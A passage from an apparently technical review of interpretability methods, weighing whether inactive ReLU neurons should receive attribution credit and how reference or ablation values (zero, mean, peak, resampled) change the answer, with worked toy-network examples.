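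Khakzar and colleagues also argue that a positive activation means a feature is present in the input and a zero means it is missing, so an inactive neuron's feature can't be part of the evidence the network found in the image.

Khakzar and colleagues support this with an experiment on pruning, which removes neurons while trying to keep the output the same. Removing active neurons can switch on others that were off for the original image. They wrote a pruning algorithm to exploit this effect and ran it on VGG16 with 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they kept a tenth of the neurons, about 69% of the top-ranked ones had been inactive before pruning. The figure was only about 8% for an existing method that learns which neurons to keep, when it began from a suitable starting point.

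They then generated images that maximised the network's response using only the selected neurons. For a photograph of figs, neurons selected by contribution produced an image with recognisable figs, while most of the selections made by pruning produced something close to noise. This result is a good reason not to count neurons that pruning has switched on, but it doesn't show whether a neuron staying off matters. Restricting the network to its originally active neurons also holds all the others at zero, so the recognisable figs may depend partly on those neurons being inactive.

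### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues disagree with giving inactive neurons zero attribution because a ReLU that doesn't fire "can still carry information". Their method, DeepLIFT, runs the network on both the real input and a reference input. It then attributes the difference in output to the differences in the neurons' activations between the two runs.

Their example has two inputs, x1 and x2, and a hidden ReLU neuron y. The reference input is (0, 0), where y outputs 2 and the network outputs 0.5. At (−1, −1), y is off and the network outputs 0.1. The following formulas reproduce these numbers:

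- y = ReLU(x1 + 2·x2 + 2)
- output = 0.1 + 0.2·y

At (−1, −1), the pre-activation of y is −1, so the gradient with respect to both inputs is zero. Gradient times input and LRP therefore give x1, x2 and y no relevance. But the output is 0.4 lower than at the reference, and this change can only come through y, which fell from 2 to 0.

DeepLIFT traces the change back in three steps:

1. The output changes by −0.4, which is the weight 0.2 times the change of −2 in y. The inactive neuron therefore receives a contribution of −0.4.
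2. The pre-activation of y changes by −3, from 2 to −1, but its output changes by only −2. DeepLIFT scales each input's effect on the pre-activation by the ratio of these changes, 2/3.
3. The input x1 changes the pre-activation by −1 and x2 changes it by −2. Their contributions are −1·(2/3)·0.2 ≈ −0.13 and −2·(2/3)·0.2 ≈ −0.27, which add up to −0.4.

The bias receives no credit because it is the same for the input and the reference. Comparing with a reference therefore avoids having to decide how to handle credit that belongs to a bias, such as the one that keeps h2 off at (1, 0).

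An inactive neuron can receive credit even when the reference input is all zeros, because positive biases can activate hidden neurons on that input. Khakzar and colleagues instead use hidden activations of zero as the reference. Both references can be called a "zero baseline", but only the second guarantees that an inactive neuron receives no credit.

The same distinction explains when DeepLIFT and LRP agree. Shrikumar and colleagues say that the two methods give similar results if all reference activations are zero, which happens when the reference input and all the biases are zero. Nam and colleagues treat one version of DeepLIFT as equivalent to gradient times input in any ReLU network, but the example with y shows that this is not always true.

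Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT and gradient times input on a network trained to classify artificial DNA sequences of 200 letters. A sequence belonged to the positive class only if it contained both GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they plot, DeepLIFT highlighted both patterns, but gradient times input missed GATA. The network's hidden layers used a variant of ReLU that passes on a fraction of each negative value instead of outputting zero, so the result is evidence for comparing with a reference, but not specifically for giving credit to neurons that output exactly zero.

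### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues base conductance on integrated gradients, a method that moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the real input x and adds up the gradient along the way. For a hidden neuron y, conductance counts only the part of the gradient that runs through y:

Cond(y) = Σi (xi − xi′) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y)·(∂y/∂xi) dα

The variable α marks the position on the line, from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real input, and both derivatives are taken at that position. A neuron that is inactive at the real input can have nonzero conductance because it may be active earlier on the line.

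When the score is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, no integral is necessary. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that each neuron's conductance is then its weight times the change in its output. For the input (1, 0), this gives:

| Reference input | h1, h2 at the reference | Score at the reference | Change in s to explain | Conductance of h1 | Conductance of h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | −1 | 2 | 2·(1 − 0) = 2 | −1·(0 − 0) = 0 |
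| (3, 2) | 1, 2 | −1 | 2 | 2·(1 − 1) = 0 | −1·(0 − 2) = 2 |
| (3, 1) | 2, 1 | 2 | −1 | 2·(1 − 2) = −2 | −1·(0 − 1) = 1 |

All of the change in score is attributed to h1 when the baseline is (0, 0), and to h2, the inactive neuron, when the baseline is (3, 2). Both results correctly describe a difference between two inputs. In the second case, h1 has the same output at (3, 2) as at (1, 0), so it can't explain why the scores differ.

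The integral also divides the credit of h2 between the inputs. On the line from (3, 2) to (1, 0), the pre-activation of h2 falls steadily from 2 to −2, so the neuron is on for the first half and off for the second. Both inputs fall by 2, so each receives −2·(−1)·(1/2) = 1 through h2, and these add up to its conductance of 2. Through h1, x1 receives −4 and x2 receives 4. These cancel, so a neuron with zero conductance can still contribute large amounts to the attributions of individual inputs.

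In the table, the conductance of an inactive neuron is the negative of its weight times its output at the reference. Being off therefore raises the class score if the neuron counts against the class and lowers it if the neuron counts in favour. If the neuron is off at both the reference and the input, the table's formula gives zero. In deeper networks, such a neuron can still have some conductance if it switches on partway between the two and the later layers respond differently as it rises and falls. DeepLIFT assigns it zero because it compares only the reference and the input.

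Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with gradient times activation in two ways. They first switched off one filter at a time in an image classifier and correlated each score with the resulting drop in the prediction. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.79 for conductance. They warn that this test favours gradient times activation, because switching off one filter is much like taking a gradient. A method also can't do better on this test by giving credit to a neuron that is already off.

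The other test measured how well a small classifier could tell five ImageNet classes apart when trained only on a few filters selected by each score. Averaged over four sets of classes, accuracy with five filters was 68.9% for conductance and 56.9% for gradient times activation. With 20 filters, it was 87.8% and 84.4%. Conductance selected more informative filters, but the test doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from inactive neurons.

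### Ablation as a choice of reference

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation a with a value v. If the neuron's weight into the score is w, the score falls by w·(a − v), which is the formula from the table with v as the reference. At (1, 0), h2 outputs 0, so setting it to 0 leaves the score unchanged. Setting it to 2, its output at (3, 2), lowers the score from 1 to −1 and changes the class to B.

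Researchers commonly use zero, the neuron's mean over a set of inputs, or its value on another input, which they call resampling. A less common choice is the peak, the value that the neuron takes most often. Suppose the set of inputs consists of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.2), (3, 1) and (3, 2), on which h2 outputs 0, 0, 1 and 2. The results at (1, 0) are:

| Replacement for h2 | Value | New score | New class |
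|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1 | A |
| Peak | 0 | 1 | A |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.25 | A |
| Resampled | 0, 1 or 2 | 1, 0 or −1 | A, B or B |

Mean ablation gives the inactive neuron an effect of 0.75. Resampling gives the same average effect but changes the predicted class in half of the draws. Peak ablation gives the same result as zero ablation for any ReLU neuron that is off for most inputs, because the neuron's most common output is zero.

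Shapley values require the same choice. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) uses them to find the neurons responsible for a network's correct and incorrect predictions. According to *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), *Neuron Shapley* replaces removed neurons with their means, not with zero. With mean replacement, h2 in the example would have a Shapley value of 0.75 at (1, 0), so the proof by Khakzar and colleagues no longer applies.

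### Which replacement damages a model least

One way to choose a replacement value is to pick the one that harms the model least. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, reason that ablation harms a model by removing the information the neuron provided, and that it may also do harm by giving later layers a value they don't normally receive. The first kind of harm is the same for every constant, so the constant that does the least total harm also does the least harm of the second kind.

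They replaced randomly chosen neurons in three language models and in ViT, an image classifier. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was right after they replaced half of the neurons. The three text models had several versions of resampling, so the last column gives a range for them:

| Model | Intact | Peak | Mean | Zero | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 55.1% | 44.5% | 42.4% | 41.8% | 26.0% to 29.9% |
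| Mistral 7B | 60.1% | 51.3% | 49.7% | 48.0% | 17.9% to 27.0% |
| RoBERTa Large | 73.0% | 52.6% | 51.1% | 48.7% | 16.1% to 24.8% |
| ViT | 80.3% | 47.7% | 48.7% | 48.7% | 39.3% |

Peak ablation did best in the three language models, but its lead over mean ablation was at most 2.2 percentage points. In OPT, the results for mean and zero ablation varied by about that much between random selections of neurons. Resampling was far worse in all three models. When Pochinkov and colleagues replaced 90% of the neurons, the order changed in RoBERTa, where zero ablation gave 11.2%, mean ablation 10.5% and peak ablation 6.4%.

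These neurons are in attention layers and have no ReLU. Most have values spread evenly around zero, so their peak, mean and zero are nearly the same, which explains the small differences. For a ReLU neuron, the mean is above zero unless the neuron is dead, and the choice among them determines whether an inactive neuron has any effect. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest, as a working model, that a neuron has a default value when the input contains nothing relevant to it. For a ReLU neuron that is usually off, this default would be zero, which gives some support for choosing zero.

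Li and Janson make a similar distinction between deleting information and "spoofing", which means inserting false information. If h2 is set to 2, the rest of the network receives the value it would receive for (3, 2), although the input is (1, 0). To minimize spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that changes the model's predictions least on average over a set of inputs. By definition, no other replacement that ignores the input can change the predictions less on average, so any additional change must come from spoofing.

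They tested this in the language model GPT-2-small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did only 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the mean, and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the apparent importance under zero ablation was therefore spoofing, at least for components of this size.

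The method measures importance over many inputs, so it needs a comparison set to explain a single prediction. For one input alone, the best constant is the neuron's actual value, so every neuron, active or not, would have an importance of zero. If damage is measured as squared error in the score over the four inputs above, the best constant for h2 is its mean, 0.75. h2 then has an effect at (1, 0), where it is inactive, but only because it is active for other inputs in the set.

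### Work on replacement values since 2025

Several papers from 2026 test how much their results depend on the replacement value. *Through the Looking Glass* reports the largest effect. It describes a test that keeps only a circuit, a small part of a model that researchers believe is responsible for a behaviour, and replaces everything else. The model kept its original prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. Replacing the circuit instead gave results within seven points of one another for all three values.

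In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the score for ranking GPT-2-small's attention heads by ordinary ablation ranged from 0.60 with zeros to 0.75 with means. The paper's method, which also measures each head's effect after other parts have been ablated, gave a more stable ranking. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that ablating neurons with means gave more variable results than ablating them with zeros, so it used zeros. Stable results are a practical advantage of zeros, but they don't show that zero is the right comparison.

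Other conclusions hold whichever replacement is used. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the neurons most important to one kind of task and found that accuracy fell more on that kind than on others, whether the replacements were zeros, means or values from a paired input. Such checks support comparisons between groups of neurons, but they provide little evidence about how much credit one inactive neuron should get for one prediction.

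Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacements on one scale. They pair a true statement with a false one that differs in a single detail, and record a neuron's activation on each, a and a′. A replacement value v then has the dose:

λ = 2·(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′)/2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of −1 gives it the value from the other statement, and a dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint m of the two values. Zero ablation gives a dose of 0 only if m is zero.

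Zero ablation never has a neutral dose for a ReLU neuron that is active for only one of the two inputs. For example, h2 outputs 0 at (1, 0) and 2 at (3, 2). Setting h2 to zero is a dose of 1 at (1, 0), which changes nothing, and a dose of −1 at (3, 2), which is a complete swap. The neutral value is 1. Setting h2 to 1 lowers the score at (1, 0) to 0 and raises the score at (3, 2) from −1 to 0, so the two scores become equal.

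Ahmad and colleagues found one or two neurons in each of four language models that accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the correct verdict, true or false. When they varied the dose given to these neurons, the contributions of 68 of the 81 later model parts they measured changed roughly linearly with the dose for doses between −1 and 1. Where the relationship is linear, results from different replacement values can be converted into one another. The four models don't use ReLU, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment on a model that does.

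### Is the reference arbitrary?

If the credit of h2 can be 0 or 2 depending on the reference, one can object that the credit describes the researcher's choice of reference more than the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) raises this problem for zero ablation, noting that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component, and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation.

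One reply is that methods without an explicit reference still use one implicitly. Khakzar and colleagues state that their result holds with zero as the baseline for a missing feature, and Shrikumar and colleagues describe gradient times input as an estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a method which divides a difference between two outputs must depend on the choice of baseline, because without a baseline there is no difference to divide. It also warns that a baseline of zero can confuse "important to the model" with "not equal to zero". This confusion would always give inactive neurons no credit.

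Another reply, given in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), is that the reference determines which question is being asked. "Why is the score higher at (1, 0) than at (0, 0)?" and "Why is it higher than at (3, 2)?" are different questions, so they can have different answers. This answers the objection when someone has a particular comparison in mind, but often nobody does, and the paper acknowledges that the choice is hard. For a weather model, the reference could be the average for that day of the year, another forecast or a long-term mean, which may be a state that never occurs.

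Some researchers look for a rule that narrows the choice of reference. For microscope slides with tumours, *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) takes the reference from slides without tumours, because zeros may represent something unintended in the model and the mean tends to favour the more common class. But requiring a reference from the opposite class does not determine which one to use for h2, because (0, 0) and (3, 2) both belong to class B and have the same score.

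Averaging over many references makes the result less dependent on any one of them. *FRInGe* (2026) lists several methods that do this, including one that draws references from the training data. With (0, 0) and (3, 2) as equally likely references, h1 and h2 each receive 1 of the 2 points to explain. The researcher still has to choose which inputs to average over. Any neuron that is inactive on the input being explained but active on some of the references can receive a share of the credit, so an explanation may include thousands of inactive neurons.

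A stricter rule would use the nearest input that the network assigns to the other class. For (1, 0), that input is (0.75, 0.25), where h2 is still off, so h1 gets all the credit. For (2, 0.9), where the pre-activation of h2 is only −0.1, the nearest class B input is (1.87, 1.29). There h2 outputs 0.16, and it receives 0.16 of the 1.2 points to explain. This rule gives credit to an inactive neuron only if the neuron is active at the nearest input in another class, but finding that input is hard in a large network.

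## Does the importance of the pattern show that inactive neurons deserve credit?

The credit that an attribution method gives an inactive neuron depends on the reference, and researchers disagree about which reference to use. Han et al. and Szymanski et al. instead argue that inactive neurons should be included because the prediction depends on the activation pattern.

### Two arguments from the pattern

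Han and colleagues argue in four steps:

1. Image classifiers keep much of their accuracy when they receive only the activation pattern, so the pattern matters to the prediction.
2. Active and inactive neurons both contribute to the pattern, so inactive neurons matter too.
3. The ReLU erases the contributions that earlier neurons made to an inactive neuron.
4. An explanation should therefore measure contributions before the ReLU, where it can include those made to inactive neurons.

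In an appendix, they write that APOP has "proven" the need to consider both active and inactive neurons.

Several years earlier, Szymanski and colleagues made the related argument that whatever switches neurons off regulates what the active ones compute. They accept that inactive neurons "do not directly contribute" to the output. They also point out that a gradient describes how a neuron responds only while the pattern stays the same, and that even small changes to an image often change the pattern. In the later version of their paper, they write that the active neurons determine the entire computation, but many other neurons must be inactive for those particular neurons to be the active ones. They call the importance of inactive neurons a hypothesis, so their claim is more cautious than that of Han and colleagues.

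### What a list of active neurons already contains

The APOP results support step 1, at least for the eight networks tested. Step 2 is harder to accept. Anyone who knows which neurons a network has can reconstruct the whole pattern from a list of the active ones, because every neuron missing from the list must be off. In the example network, where h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3), the list at the input (1, 0) contains only h1, so the pattern must be "on, off". A list of the inactive neurons would give the same information, so the accuracy of a prediction from the pattern can't show how to divide the credit between active and inactive neurons.

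The same is true of the affine function that the pattern selects. At (1, 0), its weights come from h1 alone, so a list of the active neurons is enough to write it down.

One could divide the information in the pattern by how surprising each state is. Suppose that each neuron is on for 17% of images, independently of the others. Learning that a neuron is on then gives log2(1/0.17) ≈ 2.6 bits of information, and learning that it is off gives about 0.27 bits. Because off states are more common, inactive neurons still supply about a third of the total. If neurons were on half the time, they would supply half. But real neurons aren't independent, and the calculation measures information about the pattern, which may have little to do with the class.

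### From on/off states to graded contributions

Step 3 is correct, since h2 outputs 0 whether its pre-activation is −2 or −200. A researcher can still calculate the contributions to h2 from the weights and the earlier activations, so step 4 is possible. But later layers receive the same zero in both cases, so the size of the negative pre-activation can't affect the prediction through h2.

APOP therefore does not fully support the conclusion that Han and colleagues draw from it. The recorded masks contain only ones and zeros, whereas their method uses the size of the contributions to each pre-activation. At most, APOP supports crediting an inactive neuron for being off, not for having a pre-activation far below zero.

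Han and colleagues also compare heatmaps made with and without the values that the ReLU removes, and find the ones made without them, from post-activations, "too sparse". But they judge this by eye, and elsewhere in the paper they score sparser heatmaps as better. We would also expect sparser heatmaps if inactive neurons deserve no credit.

In a follow-up by the same group, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) still use pre-activations, but their stated reason is that this lets the method work with many activation functions. That practical advantage holds whether or not inactive neurons deserve credit. They also say they do not claim "formal causal identification".

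Szymanski and colleagues argue that which neurons are active depends on others being inactive. This claim is ambiguous in a similar way. Within one layer, it is true only in the sense that the active and inactive neurons together make up the layer. The state of h1 depends on x1 and x2 and would be the same if h2 didn't exist. Between layers, the dependence can be causal. For example, the second-layer neuron h3 = ReLU(0.5 − h1) is active at (0, 1) only because h1 is inactive.

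One of their experimental results also makes it hard to separate inactive neurons from active ones. They produced heatmaps from the inactive neurons of a layer and found that adding the active neurons made little difference. They say this is because the calculation already takes the active neurons into account. In a deep network, the input reaches an inactive neuron only through active neurons in earlier layers, so a heatmap of what keeps it off also reflects what those neurons do.

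### What if the neuron had been on?

The best reply to the objection about lists is that credit depends on what would have happened if a neuron's output had been different, not on how much information a list contains. At (1, 0), the network would have chosen class B if h2 had output 1 with h1 unchanged. We can infer from a list containing only h1 that h2 was off, but not that the prediction depended on h2 being off.

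This alternative occurs at (2.5, 1.5), where h1 and h2 both output 1 and the network chooses class B. If no input could produce these values together, it would be much less clear why they should matter to an explanation.

The reply needs a more exact definition of "on", because two reasonable definitions give opposite results. If "on" means that h2 has a positive output, such as 1, then turning h2 on lowers the score from 1 to 0, so being off helps class A. If it means that h2's entry in the mask changes from 0 to 1 while the input stays the same, then h2 passes on its pre-activation of −2, as in APOP without the extra ReLU. The score rises from 1 to 1 + 2 = 3, so being off hurts class A. The second definition describes what the mask does, but an ordinary ReLU neuron can never output −2, so a positive output is the more natural alternative when explaining an ordinary prediction.

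The reply does show that some off states matter individually. When Geng and colleagues drop the condition "this neuron is off" from a guarantee and the verification program finds a counterexample, the neuron must be on in that counterexample. In the example network, (1, 0) is such a counterexample for h1, so the guarantee of class B depends on h1 being off. But the test concerns a whole set of inputs and doesn't measure how much an off state contributed to one score.

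### Three grounds for credit

These arguments rely on different reasons for giving a neuron credit:

- Transmission: the neuron passes a nonzero value to the next layer.
- Selection: the neuron's state helps determine which affine function the network applies.
- Difference: the output would have been different if the neuron had been in a specified alternative state.

If credit depends on transmission, an inactive neuron never receives any. This fits the view of Jung and colleagues that a neuron with an output of zero cannot transmit information forward or backward. But a zero can be informative if the neuron is often active for other inputs, so it is more accurate to say that an inactive neuron adds nothing to the next layer's sums.

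Active and inactive neurons play the same role in selecting the formula, since changing the state of either would change it. Szymanski and colleagues appeal to this fact, but by itself it doesn't determine how large a neuron's share of the credit should be, or even whether that share is positive or negative.

Comparing with an alternative can give both the amount and the sign of a neuron's credit, but someone must first choose the alternative. The credit therefore depends on a reference, which the argument from the pattern seemed to avoid.

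### Four inactive neurons

The three grounds can disagree about the same neuron, and the reason why it is off can matter. Suppose that x1 and x2 are never negative, that the input is again (1, 0), and that each of the following neurons has a weight of −1 in the score:

| Case | Neuron | Pre-activation at (1, 0) | Distance from (1, 0) to where it would switch on | Output at (0, 0) | Output at (3, 2) |
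|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead | ReLU(−x1 − x2 − 1) | −2 | never switches on | 0 | 0 |
| Far below zero because of x1 | ReLU(1 − 20x1) | −19 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| Off only because of its bias | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3), or h2 | −2 | 1.41 | 0 | 2 |
| Just below zero | ReLU(x2 − 0.1x1) | −0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.7 |

Each weight is −1, so a neuron's credit for difference equals its output at the reference. The last two columns therefore also show this credit for the references (0, 0) and (3, 2). None of the four neurons receives credit for transmission.

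The dead neuron doesn't receive credit on the other grounds either. It can't help select a formula because its state never varies, and there is no alternative in which it is on because no possible input activates it. The method of Szymanski and colleagues also excludes such neurons. It weights each inactive neuron by how often it is active in the training data, so a neuron that is never active has a weight of zero.

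The case for crediting an inactive neuron is strongest for the one that x1 suppresses. Without x1, it would output 1 and lower the score for class A, so part of x1's effect is to keep it off. It is the only one of the four neurons that receives credit when the reference is (0, 0). The amount doesn't depend on how strongly x1 suppresses the neuron. If x1 were 0.1, the pre-activation would be −1 instead of −19, but the neuron would still output 0 and receive a credit of 1.

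Neuron h2 is different because nothing in the input holds it below zero. Its pre-activation is already −3 at (0, 0), and x1 raises it to −2. The claim by Szymanski and colleagues that something in the input switches neurons off therefore does not hold for every inactive neuron. They also report the reverse case, in which neurons in convolutional layers are active although they cover only a black part of the image. Neuron h2 is inactive because x1 and x2 are too small to overcome its bias, which is why it receives credit when the reference is (3, 2).

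The bias also causes a problem for step 4 of the argument by Han and colleagues. Their method divides a layer's bias among the input positions according to the size of their activations. If x1 and x2 are two positions, then at the input (1, 0) x1 receives the whole bias of −3, because x2 is zero. Its contribution to h2 becomes 1 − 3 = −2, which makes x1 appear to suppress the neuron, even though raising x1 far enough would switch it on.

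The neuron just below zero would switch on after a very small change in the input. This matters for predicting how the score would respond to further changes, because the effect of x2 on the score would go from −2 to −3 per unit. It hardly matters for the current score, because a ReLU's output rises gradually from zero. If x2 rose to 0.2, the neuron would output 0.1 and lower the score by only 0.1. Being close to the threshold is therefore not a reason to give the neuron much credit.

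Pre-activations are also a poor guide to which of two neurons is closer to switching on. The suppressed neuron has a pre-activation of −19 and h2 has one of −2, but the suppressed neuron needs a smaller change in the input. A neuron's distance from switching on is the size of its pre-activation divided by the length of its weight vector, which is 19/20 = 0.95 for the suppressed neuron and 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 for h2. Szymanski and colleagues give more weight to neurons at a greater distance because they want to show what keeps the pattern stable. Someone who wants to know which small change would alter the pattern would rank the neurons in the opposite order.

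### Adding noise to inactive channels

In *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields*, Kobayashi and Shouno (2020) tested what happens when inactive neurons have a positive output. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet34 and PlainNet34, on ImageNet. PlainNet34 is ResNet34 without skip connections, which add a block's input to its output.

They examined the first max-pooling layer and looked for channels that output only zeros on the validation images, where a channel is the set of one filter's outputs at all positions. They call these "inactive neurons", but in the terms used here they are dead, at least on these images. At each position in such a channel, they added a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, replacing negative numbers with zero. They did this for all the inactive channels at once, and then for one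 randomly chosen inactive channel in each batch of images. The table shows the change in loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

| Network | Inactive channels | Change in loss with noise in all of them | Change in loss with noise in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 13 | +1.27 | +0.024 |
| PlainNet34 | 2 | −0.0000017 | −0.0000008 |

If this is the usual cross-entropy loss, an increase of 1.27 means that the probability of the correct label fell by a factor of about 3.6 in a typical case. Noise in a single channel lowered it by about 2%. Thirteen times the single-channel effect is only 0.31, so the combined effect was about four times what adding up the separate effects would suggest. Individual scores based on the single-channel test therefore could not account for the combined result.

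In PlainNet34, the changes are small enough to be rounding errors. The later layers probably give these two channels almost no weight, although Kobayashi and Shouno do not report the weights.

Kobayashi and Shouno conclude that the inactive neurons in ResNet34 affect classification. They hypothesize that skip connections are the reason, but do not test this. A skip connection carries the noise into the channel with the same number after the next block. Later layers may use that channel for features unlike those in the first layer. If so, the noise would corrupt those features even though the first layer never uses the channel.

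The result shows that later layers of ResNet34 depend on these channels staying at or near zero. But the zeros are the same whether the network labels a photograph "dog" or "cat", so the result doesn't show that they explain why it chooses one label over the other. The zeros are more like a fixed part of the network, such as a bias. The noise also gives later layers values they never receive from these channels on the validation images, so the damage is an example of what Li and Janson call spoofing.

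The experiment also lacks a comparison with active channels. If the same noise in 13 active channels raised the loss by 5, the inactive channels would seem relatively unimportant, but if it raised the loss by 0.1, they would seem unusually sensitive. Kobayashi and Shouno don't report the change in accuracy either.

Forcing a neuron on can reveal a dependence that setting neurons to zero misses. But it can't distinguish a neuron that could have been active from one that couldn't. At (1, 0), setting the dead neuron from the table to 1 has the same effect as setting h2 to 1, although no input could give the dead neuron that value.

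A better test would use only neurons that are active for some real images and set them to values they take on those images. It would also change active neurons in the same layer by similar amounts. Even then, some combinations of values might never occur, because an image that activates one neuron usually changes many others. Researchers could check for this by comparing the layer's altered activations with its activations on real images.

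## Methods that assign relevance before the activation function

Szymanski et al. and Han et al. each built their view of inactive neurons into an attribution method. Both methods use pre-activations, so an input can receive relevance for helping to keep a neuron off. But neither method gives an inactive neuron a share of the class score. The first shows what keeps a layer's activation pattern stable, and the second divides relevance among positions in the image.

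### Inactive state sensitivity

In the January 2020 version of their paper, Szymanski and colleagues introduced inactive state sensitivity (Insens). It looks for changes to the input that would push a layer's inactive neurons further below zero.

Insens starts from the affine function v = w·x + b, which gives a neuron's pre-activation v as long as no earlier neuron changes state. The point closest to x at which this function equals zero is:

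c = x − (v / w·w)·w

Szymanski and colleagues call c the neuron's centre and compare it to the reference in DeepLIFT. A researcher has to choose DeepLIFT's reference, whereas the centre follows from the network and the input. The neuron's vector is the step from the centre to the input:

ω = x − c = (v / w·w)·w

For h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3) at (1, 0), v is −2 and w is (1, 1), so ω = (−2/2)·(1, 1) = (−1, −1). This direction means that lowering both inputs equally is the most direct way to move h2 further from switching on. The centre is (2, 1), where the pre-activation is 2 + 1 − 3 = 0. The length of ω, about 1.41, is the distance from (1, 0) to the centre, where h2 would switch on.

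To get one heatmap for a whole layer, Szymanski and colleagues multiply each inactive neuron's vector by the share of training inputs for which the neuron is on, and add up the results:

Ω = Σ (m/N)·ω

Here m is the number of training inputs, out of N, that activate the neuron. The weighting reflects their view that a neuron that never activates may represent an arbitrary pattern, while one that usually activates but doesn't for this input is more informative. They call the result an average, although the formula doesn't divide by the number of neurons. Omitting the division doesn't affect the heatmap because its colours show only relative size.

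The four inactive neurons from the last section can serve as a small layer. Suppose that the input is (1, 0) and the training inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 2):

| Neuron | ω | Share of training inputs with the neuron on | Weighted vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(−x1 − x2 − 1), dead | (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| ReLU(1 − 20x1), off because of x1 | (0.95, 0) | 1/4 | (0.24, 0) |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3), or h2 | (−1, −1) | 1/2 | (−0.5, −0.5) |
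| ReLU(x2 − 0.1x1), just below zero | (0.01, −0.10) | 1/2 | (0.005, −0.05) |

The total is about (−0.26, −0.55). Insens draws positive values in red and negative values in blue, so both inputs would be blue. This means that lowering them would make the pattern more stable. x2 has the stronger value, even though the input itself is zero, because raising it could switch on two of the neurons. The value for x1 combines two opposing effects, since raising x1 would keep the second neuron off but bring h2 closer to switching on.

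This calculation uses no weights from the layer to the score, so the map would be the same for every class and wouldn't change if the four neurons counted for class A instead of against it. Insens therefore deals only with the selection of the network's formula. It can't show whether a neuron being off raised or lowered a particular score.

The distances are less reliable in deeper layers because the affine function holds only within the current linear region, and the centre may lie outside it.

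### Noise around handwritten digits

Szymanski and colleagues applied Insens to the last hidden layer of their small MNIST network. The heatmaps emphasised the contrast between a digit and the dark pixels immediately around it. If the network depends on that contrast, noise in the rest of the background should do less harm than noise next to the digit.

They tested this on 10,000 images without retraining the network, always leaving the digit itself free of noise:

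| Where the background stays clean | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everywhere (original images) | 99.4% |
| Within 3 pixels of the digit | 87% |
| In a frame at the edge of the image, with as many clean pixels | 45% |
| Nowhere | 32% |

For the three noisy versions, the table uses the rounded figures in the main text. The appendix gives 86.0%, 44.9% and 31.7%.

The frame is a good control because it has the same number of clean pixels as the outline. The difference of 42 percentage points must therefore come from where those pixels are. Noise further away also lowers accuracy, which is still 12 points below the original when the outline is clean.

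The result confirms that the network needs the pixels around the digit, but it isn't strong evidence for looking at inactive neurons. The first layer's filters cover five by five pixels, so a filter centred on the digit reaches only two pixels beyond it. A clean three-pixel border therefore leaves the pre-activations of all first-layer neurons centred on the digit unchanged, whether those neurons are active or inactive. Szymanski and colleagues also didn't use other methods' heatmaps to choose which pixels to keep clean, although they acknowledge that those methods hint at the same contrast.

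A second test compared heatmaps from trained and untrained networks. If the two look alike, the heatmap probably repeats features of the image and shows little about what the network has learned. Szymanski and colleagues trained 20 networks and used 100 CIFAR-10 images for each. For the last hidden layer, the correlation between Insens maps from trained and untrained networks was low, about the same as for gradients and integrated gradients. It was higher for layers closer to the input. The researchers suggest that early layers pass on most of the image and later layers gradually filter it. If so, the early-layer maps may well be correct but reveal little about training.

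Insens was less clear when an image contained two digits. Szymanski and colleagues trained a network on pairs of one even and one odd digit, with the even digit as the correct label. It reached 99.5% accuracy. LRP coloured the relevant digit red and the other blue, while Insens tended to outline the relevant digit more clearly. For other pairs, such as two even digits, they found it hard to say what the Insens maps revealed about the decision. One would expect this from a map that doesn't depend on the class.

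### Singular pattern analysis

In the later version of the paper, Szymanski and colleagues replace Insens with singular pattern analysis, which looks for patterns that many neurons in a layer share. They can apply it separately to a layer's active and inactive neurons.

The first step divides each neuron's pre-activation among the inputs. Input j receives (xj − cj)·wj, where c is again the neuron's centre. Substituting the formula for c gives:

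contribution of input j = v·wj² / (w·w)

These contributions add up to v, so they include the bias. But because wj² is never negative, they all have the same sign as v. At (1, 0), each input receives −1 for h2, although x1 raises the pre-activation of h2 from −3 to −2.

The second step puts these contributions in a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Singular value decomposition then breaks the table into perpendicular patterns. Each pattern has one overall strength, and one coefficient per neuron that indicates how much of the pattern that neuron's column contains. For an image, each pattern is a heatmap.

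For h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 at (1, 0), the columns are (0.5, 0.5) and (−1, −1). The second is −2 times the first, so there is only one pattern, (0.71, 0.71), with a strength of 1.58 and coefficients of 0.45 and −0.89. Squaring the weights has removed the distinction between h1, which responds to the difference between the inputs, and h2, which responds to their sum. Larger networks produce more patterns because their weights differ in size, but squaring still removes the signs of the weights.

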